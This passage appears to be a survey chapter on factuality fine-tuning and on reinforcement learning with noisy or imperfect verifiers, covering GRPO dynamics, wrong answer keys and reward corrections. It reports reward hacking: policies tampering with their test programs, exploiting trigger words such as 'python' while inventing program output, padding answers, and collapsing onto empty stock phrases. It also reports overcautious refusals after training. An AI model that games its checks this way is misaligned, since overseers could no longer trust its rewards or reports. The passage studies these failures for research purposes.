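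After ordinary fine-tuning, outside sources supported 36% of the claims in the model's biographies. After fine-tuning on the recalled claims, they supported 56%. Another method, which had the model write its own answers and kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, reached 42%. The two methods started from different texts, so the difference between them can't be attributed only to using recall instead of evidence. But the recall-trained model declined to write 252 of 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the ordinary one, and its total of supported claims fell by half. It also refused some requests that needed no facts, mostly for creative writing.

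To isolate the effect of familiarity, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training set while keeping the questions and the number of refusals fixed. Outside sources supported 39% of the claims in the resulting biographies when none of the training claims were known, 40% when half were, and 52% when all were. With all of them known, refusals also rose from 4 to 214, even though the training set contained no more examples of refusing. This rise is some evidence for the habit of guessing that Kaplan's experiment could not detect. The small difference between none and half suggests that a filter that removes only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

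A model can confidently recall a popular falsehood, so familiarity does not show that a claim is true. Becker's method limits this risk by requiring a claim to appear in a human answer and pass the recall test. In epistemic training, the model supplies both the claim and the evidence for it, so a misconception that the probe misses goes back into training.

### Training against a fact-checker

A developer can also let the model write freely and reward it for accuracy. A model asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma might write that he is a flutist born in Paris in 1951. The checker splits this into three claims, about his instrument, birthplace and year of birth. It looks each one up and finds support only for Paris, since he plays the cello and was born in 1955. The answer scores one out of three, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

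Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used automatic checks because human checking was too expensive, with professional fact-checkers taking about nine minutes per biography. They sampled several answers to each question, scored them against Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They also tried a score that needs no documents. For this, they turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Their best seven-billion-parameter models made 58% fewer factual errors than Llama-2-chat in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers. A preferred answer can still contain false sentences, so *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect sentences in the others.

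These methods learn from a fixed set of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, moved the checker into reinforcement learning, where it scores new answers as the model changes. Their checker is a faster version of VeriScore, a program in which one language model extracts claims and another compares them with Google results. Running the steps in parallel cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. If T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number that the evidence supports, the reward is

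F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had expected accuracy alone to produce short answers, because one safe fact is much easier to get right than 50. Fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten sampled answers had cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. The table shows how changing the weights in reinforcement learning affected Llama-3.1-8B, with results averaged over six sets of questions.

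| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

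When accuracy was the only reward, the answers became more detailed. The "+ 1" in the first term probably helps explain this, although its stated purpose is to avoid dividing by zero. A single correct claim scores only 1/2, while 50 correct claims score 50/51. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the chance that the checker supports it is greater than the current score, F/(T + 1), whether or not the claim helps answer the question.

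A reward for detail strengthens that incentive. In the second trained model in the table, accuracy and detail rose but the judge's preference for the answers fell, because the model was padding them with general truths. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then recited facts about immigration law. The relevance term removed most of this padding. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' main model has no detail reward (λ = 0), yet it makes 23% more supported claims than the original model. Adding a small detail reward to the relevance term makes answers somewhat more detailed, but slightly lowers accuracy and the judge's preference for them.

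The same kind of checker produced both the reward and the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the checker's quirks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the original VeriScore and a stronger judge for the final evaluation, which reduces this risk, but no one checked the answers by hand.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the claim-by-claim score with a single verdict. Their verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against passages from the web. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong claims fell from 76% to 46%, compared with 52% after training on VeriScore. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

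On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, training with the single verdict barely changed the model's score, from 54.7 to 53.9, while training with the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because Chen, Asai and colleagues mention no relevance term in their description of the VeriScore reward, and in the earlier study that reward also made answers less helpful when it lacked one.

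On short questions, training with the single verdict led the model to abstain, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. The model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the instructions required an answer, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

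The single verdict creates a stronger incentive to say little than the claim-by-claim score does. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the chance of a reward. A separate penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities preserves detail. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it solved the problem. The right setting presumably depends on the model, so a developer has to watch for short answers as well as wrong ones.

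The two rewards also fail differently when the search finds nothing useful. VeriScore counts a claim without evidence as unsupported even if it is true, so the model learns to prefer well-documented facts. The single verdict penalises only contradictions, so a false claim gets the full reward if the search finds nothing to contradict it.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discourages both padding and overly short answers by scoring each answer against a checklist of facts relevant to the question. The reward combines the share of these facts that the answer covers with a truthfulness score from a separate model. Irrelevant truths don't increase coverage, and short answers cover few of the facts. The checklist is drawn from facts that the original model could already express and that a check had confirmed, so the reward doesn't push the model to state things it never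 knew. Preparing the checklist in advance avoids web searches during training, but relevant facts missing from it earn no credit for coverage.

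## Reinforcement learning against a verifier that makes mistakes

A false example in a fine-tuning set doesn't change during training. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers, so it can encounter the same verifier mistake thousands of times. Random mistakes largely average out, but the policy may learn to exploit systematic ones.

### Eight answers to one question

RLVR usually uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces an answer according to its advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's mean. A rule called clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, since the policy generated the answer.

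Suppose four of eight answers are right. A perfect verifier accepts those four, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, and each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A verifier with α = β = 25% would typically accept three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. The mean and standard deviation don't change, but one right answer gets −1 and one wrong answer gets +1. The right answers then average +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, so the gap is half as large, which matches this verifier's J of 0.5.

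This holds generally for random errors, as Gupta and Joshi show. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 − β, which equals α + J, and a wrong one with probability α. Both cases fit

expected reward = α + J × c.

If a share a of the answers is right, the expected group mean is α + J × a. Subtracting it leaves

J × (c − a).

Subtracting the group mean removes α and leaves J(c − a), which is J times the signal a perfect verifier would give. Rewarding wrong answers does no special harm if the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often, because α is then part of every answer's expected reward and favours none of them.

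*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/σ. On a question that the policy gets wrong 90% of the time, this gap is 1.45 for a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, but 2.74 for a verifier that rejects 30% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, although J is 0.7 for both. If the policy gets the question right 90% of the time, the two figures swap. False positives should therefore slow learning more on hard questions, and false negatives more on easy ones.

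### How the share of wrong answers changes

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the share of wrong answers, w, that the policy gives to a question. They describe the policy's tendency to answer wrongly by a number z, with w = 1/(1 + e^−z). The average push on z is −w(1 − w) × J/σ, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because there is then little to compare. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

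dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ = √(q(1 − q)), with q = 1 − β − Jw the share of answers that the verifier accepts.

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side, so there are three regimes:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts at random, with no tendency to improve or get worse.
- If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers rises towards one.

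The final accuracy is the same for every positive J, and noise only changes how long training takes to reach it. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. According to their equation, this is true when about half of the answers are wrong, but when 90% are wrong and α = β = 25%, progress is about three times slower than with a perfect verifier. False negatives also slow the last stage of learning, making w fall in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of steps.

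If the policy never answers a question correctly, w is exactly 1 and stays there, because training has no right answer to reinforce.

### Random errors in experiments

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs, and flipped some of the test results at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the noise-free run by the end of training. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. The tasks were hard for the model, so the lower accuracy with mostly false positives also fits the equation.

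A policy can learn from a very noisy verifier. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. They flipped the rewards on some questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions was rewarded and every right one was not. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500 and reached 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% flipped, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

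A different model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed under the same treatment when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts slow learning. The equation describes the average update, but each actual update is computed from a limited number of answers. When the signal is weak, a run of bad updates may damage a model before the average improvement takes effect.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied the amount and pattern of the noise. They trained models on 374 short Python tasks with three tests each and measured the share of tests passed on 90 other tasks. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result for a whole group of answers at once. Noise of up to 15% lowered peak performance by at most 2 points. The table shows results late in training for Qwen3-8B, which scored 89.0% without noise.

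| Groups flipped | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The intervals are wide, so the results at 10% and 20% are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly 3 points. The intervals also include only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the small number of test problems.

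Finer-grained noise lowered scores more. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual answers or test results instead of whole groups, peak scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the average signal shrinks to exactly J times its original size, which is 0.8 here. When most answers in the group agree, flipping individual answers also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the signal further. With right-or-wrong rewards, if 90% of the answers are wrong, the signal shrinks to about 0.63 of its original size.

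It is less clear whether more computation can make up for noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes experiments with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Sampling more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training, and the benefit of each increase shrank quickly. These experiments don't quite test the equation, which predicts recovery after more training steps, because extra answers make each step less erratic without making the average step larger. False negatives also did more harm than false positives, the reverse of Rad's result on code. The equation may explain this, since school maths is easier for these models than Rad's programming tasks were for the models trained on them.

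Many training recipes also penalize the model for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, training with noise may never reach the accuracy it would reach without noise, however many steps it runs. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. In one study with such a penalty and no clipping, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training recipe may account for some of that loss.

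### False positives that the policy can learn

The derivation of J assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers that accept some wrong answers more often than others. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and added artificial faults to the verifier. The table shows each model's accuracy on new sums after 500 training steps.

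| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
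| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by up to 6 points, except when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, which lowered them by 13.5. Systematic false negatives barely lowered them here, because the model learned to avoid the formatting mark. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

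Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier tolerated near misses, α rose to almost 100% by about step 50. After that, the verifier rewarded nearly every answer, so every advantage was close to zero and accuracy stopped improving. α also rose with each of the two keywords, but the model kept most of its skill with one and lost it with the other.

The difference came from what the models did along with the keyword. They put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and then did the sum properly. With "python", they wrote a program and made up its output because they couldn't run it, so rewarding the word also rewarded invented results.

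### Reachability and advantage

A false positive can take over only if the policy already writes the trigger now and then, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" in its answers, the fault in the verifier had no effect. A verifier that accepted wrong answers of a certain length was also hard to exploit, because the models could not control their length precisely. In most versions of that experiment, α stayed below 30%.

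The trigger also has to earn more reward than the alternatives. An untrained model that tries to solve these sums earns a reward about 20% of the time, whereas one that writes the keyword earns it every time. Once most answers contain the keyword, nearly all answers earn the same reward, so training no longer favours right answers over wrong ones. Accuracy then depends on how well the behaviour that comes with the keyword solves sums.

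Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same question. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and four of the phrases show the pattern.

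| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When a phrase accompanied good work, it spread and led to a plateau, whether it was common or rare at the start. "Reason step by" was common and accompanied bad work, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions without giving an answer. "Let me verify" accompanied equally bad work but was rarer, and it disappeared before the policy learned to depend on it.

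Making the same trigger less reliable can also keep models from exploiting it. When "python" earned a wrongful reward only 50% of the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. This is probably because they could soon earn more reward by solving problems correctly. Just sampling less randomly from the untrained Qwen model raised its accuracy from 21% to 53%, so it needed little training to solve problems more often than the trigger worked. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, the Qwen run began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

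The error rate at the start of training predicts none of this. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted only some of the wrong answers that the verifier tolerating near misses on both sides accepted, so its α was lower at the start, but it did more damage, especially to OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

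These results all come from one arithmetic task with faults the experimenters designed. The pattern held across three repetitions and also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Shortcuts with ordinary verifiers

Policies also find shortcuts that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi collect several cases, most of them with judge models. In one, 94% of a policy's answers became the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted even though it contained no solution. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on competition maths collapsed, mostly onto answers with no content, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. Policies have also exploited a checker that tested only the consequences of a rule, not the rule itself.

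Whether a policy learns to tamper with its verifier also depends on whether it finds a way to do so during training. In one experiment, eight models were able to tamper with the program that tested their code, but only two learned to do so by themselves. In a similar experiment, the policy's early attempts to tamper failed and it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. Tampering emerged most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward, as the comparison of rewards would predict.

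Plesner and colleagues saw a milder decline when, instead of running their tests, they had a judge model predict whether each one would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when the tests were run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did only one run with each judge and did not identify a particular shortcut. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. These figures are a useful rough guide, but a judge with high average accuracy can still have a shortcut that the policy will find.

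### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

Sometimes the verifier works but the answer key is wrong. On such a question, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answers that match the key, so β is 100% and J is −α. If the key is a random number, the policy rarely gives it, and J is close to zero. If the key is the policy's most common mistake, α might be 30% or more, and J is clearly negative. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the general point that a label influences training only if the policy can produce answers that match it.

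Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested keys of this damaging kind. They started from a dataset in which earlier researchers had replaced correct keys with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those researchers had reported that training on it worked nearly as well as training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the replacement answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong.

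They then trained the same model using this cleaned set of errors as answer keys. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. These scores were no better than those from rewarding any answer in the required format. The model received far more reward during training with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes.

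The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The increase is gradual because most questions still have a positive J when few keys are wrong, and what the model learns from those questions carries over to the rest.

Random keys, each a number between 1 and 1,000, were even worse and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. J alone doesn't explain this, since it is about zero. The few updates that did occur may have strongly reinforced lucky guesses, because an answer gets an advantage of 3.9 when it is the only one accepted out of 16, as in these experiments.

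Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 62% had errors. The five models they tested were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Qwen models, which still improved on new problems when the experimenters replaced almost every answer key with the most frequent answer that their verifier rejected. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. The Qwen result may have the fault that Zhu and Kang found, because a frequent answer that the verifier rejects is sometimes a right answer in an unexpected form, and the description of the experiment mentions no second check.

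### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 Python tasks, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the larger set of added tests. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, the two copies differed by only 0.2 points (90% interval from −0.4 to +0.7), although such errors seem dangerous because the tests repeat them every time.

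The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The most likely reason is that the tests' mistakes had no common trigger. Each leaky test suite accepts different wrong programs, so getting a wrong program rewarded on one task doesn't help the policy earn reward on the next, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

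Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and a follow-up twice as long showed no sign of growth. A stronger model might find a trick that works on many test suites. The result is also no reason to trust the training reward, which rose 8.4 points more than the model's ability justified.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues' results are mostly compatible with Zhu and Kang's, although the titles of their papers contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi explain the conflict by the type of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, which favour no particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys, which reward the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, and they chose keys that the policy was likely to match.

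This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the amount of noise matters at least as much. The 9-point loss occurred when every key was wrong, which is far more error than people mean when they call an imperfect verifier good enough. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points lies inside Plesner's interval. At 50% noise, wrong keys lowered MATH-500 scores by about 3 points, and at 40%, Lv's random flips lowered scores by 3.8 points. These comparisons are rough because the models and tasks differ, but they don't suggest that moderate noise is harmless in one study and severely damaging in the other.

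The more important exception is the exploitable error, which neither paper tests directly. A verifier with α = 5% can be good enough if the wrong answers it accepts contain unrelated mistakes, but it can ruin the model if they all share one mistake that the policy can repeat. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to check whether the accepted wrong answers have something in common. Ordinary false negatives do less damage but still lower performance. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy trained with an ordinary maths checker scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second model restored right answers that the checker had rejected.

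### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has J = 0 and should teach the model nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

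The original researchers proposed clipping as the cause. Suppose clipping lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% per update. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024, but one at 0.85 can never hit it, because the limit would be above 1. Clipping therefore limits random increases more often for rare tokens than for common ones, and over time the policy does more of what it already did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style resembling code, which happens to suit these problems.

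*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH-500 test problems and that random rewards help it recall the solutions. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The third explanation is the strength of the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a real learning signal, and that random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that robustness to noisy rewards depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task, and that contamination alone doesn't explain it.

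Contamination best explains the contrast between old and new benchmarks, although AIME 2025 is also harder, so a weaker fit between model and task might produce the same contrast. Contamination doesn't explain gains in other model families. The explanations are partly compatible, because in each the random reward carries no information and training brings out something the model already had, whether a useful style, a memorised solution or general skill. In Egashira's arithmetic results, sampling less randomly more than doubled an untrained model's accuracy, which shows how large such an effect can be.

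This makes it harder to judge how much noise a policy can tolerate, because a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 may rise whatever rewards the verifier gives. Lv's result at 40% noise comes from a Qwen2.5 model on that benchmark. However, the same model learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were flipped, so at least in that experiment, the improvement depended on the verifier being right more often than wrong.

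## Correcting for verifier errors and building better verifiers

Random errors shrink the training signal by the factor J, so a developer who has measured a verifier's error rates can rescale the signal to compensate. Rescaling doesn't correct for a wrong answer key or a trick the policy has learned for fooling the verifier, because those errors favour particular wrong answers. Correcting them requires a better verifier, or occasional checks by one the developer trusts.

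### Correcting the reward

Let the verdict be 1 when the verifier accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it. With random errors, the average verdict is α for wrong answers and α + J for right ones. Subtracting α and dividing by J gives

corrected reward = (verdict − α) ÷ J,

which averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones.

For example, if α = 10% and β = 20%, then J = 0.7. An accepted answer scores 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one scores −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.143. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average score is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average score is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

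The scores become more extreme as J shrinks. If α = 40% and β = 50%, J is only 0.1, so an accepted answer scores 6 and a rejected one scores −4. Correct answers still average 1 and incorrect ones 0, but estimating these averages as precisely as before takes more than 75 times as many answers. Dividing by J magnifies the signal and the chance errors equally, so it adds no information to the verdicts.

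Standard GRPO also cancels the correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) solves this by subtracting the variance due to noise and dividing by the standard deviation that remains. The fix matters most on questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, noise cuts the signal in standard GRPO to 70% of its normal size on a question the policy gets right half of the time, and to 56% on one it gets right a tenth of the time.

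They ran most of their experiments on Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when they flipped verdicts at random.

| Error rates | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| α = 10%, β = 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
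| α = 30%, β = 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% → 68.3% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| α = 40%, β = 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but in Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for all questions, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. This scaling may explain why the corrected Llama model beat the noise-free run by 5 points, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect. Larger steps might have improved the noise-free run too.

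The gains from the correction varied with real verifiers. Llama-3.2-1B, trained with AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rejects 39% of right answers, reached 52.5% without the correction and 59.2% with it. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. In one comparison, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the reward but kept GRPO's usual standard deviation normalization. They argue that the correction has no effect in this setup, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with another. If identical methods can differ this much between runs, a gain of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a real improvement.

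The developer also has to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, to estimate J to within 10% with 95% confidence, it is enough to label

2 ln 80 ÷ (0.1² × J²)

right answers and as many wrong ones. That is about 1,800 of each when J is 0.7, and 22,000 of each when J is 0.2. Mistakes in the estimates do limited damage, since they change the size of the updates and not their direction, as long as the estimated J has the right sign.

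### A correction that needs only β

False positives are usually harder to measure than false negatives, because someone has to find the flaw in an answer that looks right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive both the correction above and one that uses only β. The second correction weights answers so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier.

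One set of weights with this property gives each accepted answer β and each rejected answer β − 1. With β = 20%, these are 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If α is 10%, wrong answers average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore pushes down the probability of wrong answers and, on average, applies no direct push to right ones, which gain the probability that wrong answers lose. Changing α changes only the strength of the push. The weights never become extreme because they aren't divided by J, but the signal is still weak when J is small.

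Cai and colleagues estimate β during training by sending some of the checker's rejections to a small language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. In a test where the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. Egashira and colleagues say this kind of correction effectively changes the learning rate, which is consistent with the algebra when β is the same everywhere.

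### Where corrections fail

Both corrections assume that the verifier makes mistakes equally often on every question. Wrong answer keys violate this assumption badly. Suppose half the keys are wrong, and the policy's answers match the wrong key 30% of the time. J is then 1 on the questions with correct keys and about −0.3 on the others. A correction based on average rates multiplies both by the same positive number, so the policy still learns the wrong answers and learns them faster.

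Zhu and Kang tested the β-only correction on maths problems, half of which had wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes. Even with the true noise rates, which a developer would not normally know, it did no better than plain GRPO. Four other modified algorithms also failed to help consistently, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct keys. On database queries with human labelling errors, models trained with the β-only correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected labels.

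Developers can avoid estimating a verifier's error rates by trusting only its rejections. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore makes rejected answers less likely and never treats acceptance as proof of correctness. But a rejection does not identify a better answer, so the probability taken from the rejected answer may go to another wrong one.

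### A second opinion on rejections

When a rule-based checker rejects right answers in unusual formats, a second verifier can recheck its rejections. Xu and colleagues built one, TinyV, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 answers that larger models had labelled. When they used TinyV to train other models, it checked only the answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. The average score on four maths benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and training took only 6% longer.

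Some of the gain probably comes from questions the policy would otherwise learn nothing from. In an earlier experiment, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers to about half of the questions near the start of training. For some of these questions, larger models found at least one correct answer among the eight, which reduced the share of all questions with no accepted answer to 35%.

Most of the gain is on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built themselves from questions with hard-to-verify answers. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points there and an average of 0.2 points on the other three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.4 points there and an average of 1.6 on the other three. However, Xu and colleagues graded those three with Prime Verifier, which may have missed right answers that the policy had learned to express in new ways.

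Rechecking rejected answers with a second verifier can also let wrong answers through. Suppose the first verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the second accepts 90% of the right answers it rechecks and 5% of the wrong ones. Together they have a false negative rate β of 1% and a false positive rate α of 5%. J rises from 0.90 to 0.94, but the developer has replaced false negatives, which mostly slow learning, with false positives that the policy might exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's own false positive rate. A test suite's usual error is to accept wrong programs, so the second verifier should recheck the programs that pass instead.

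### Why a far better verifier may barely help

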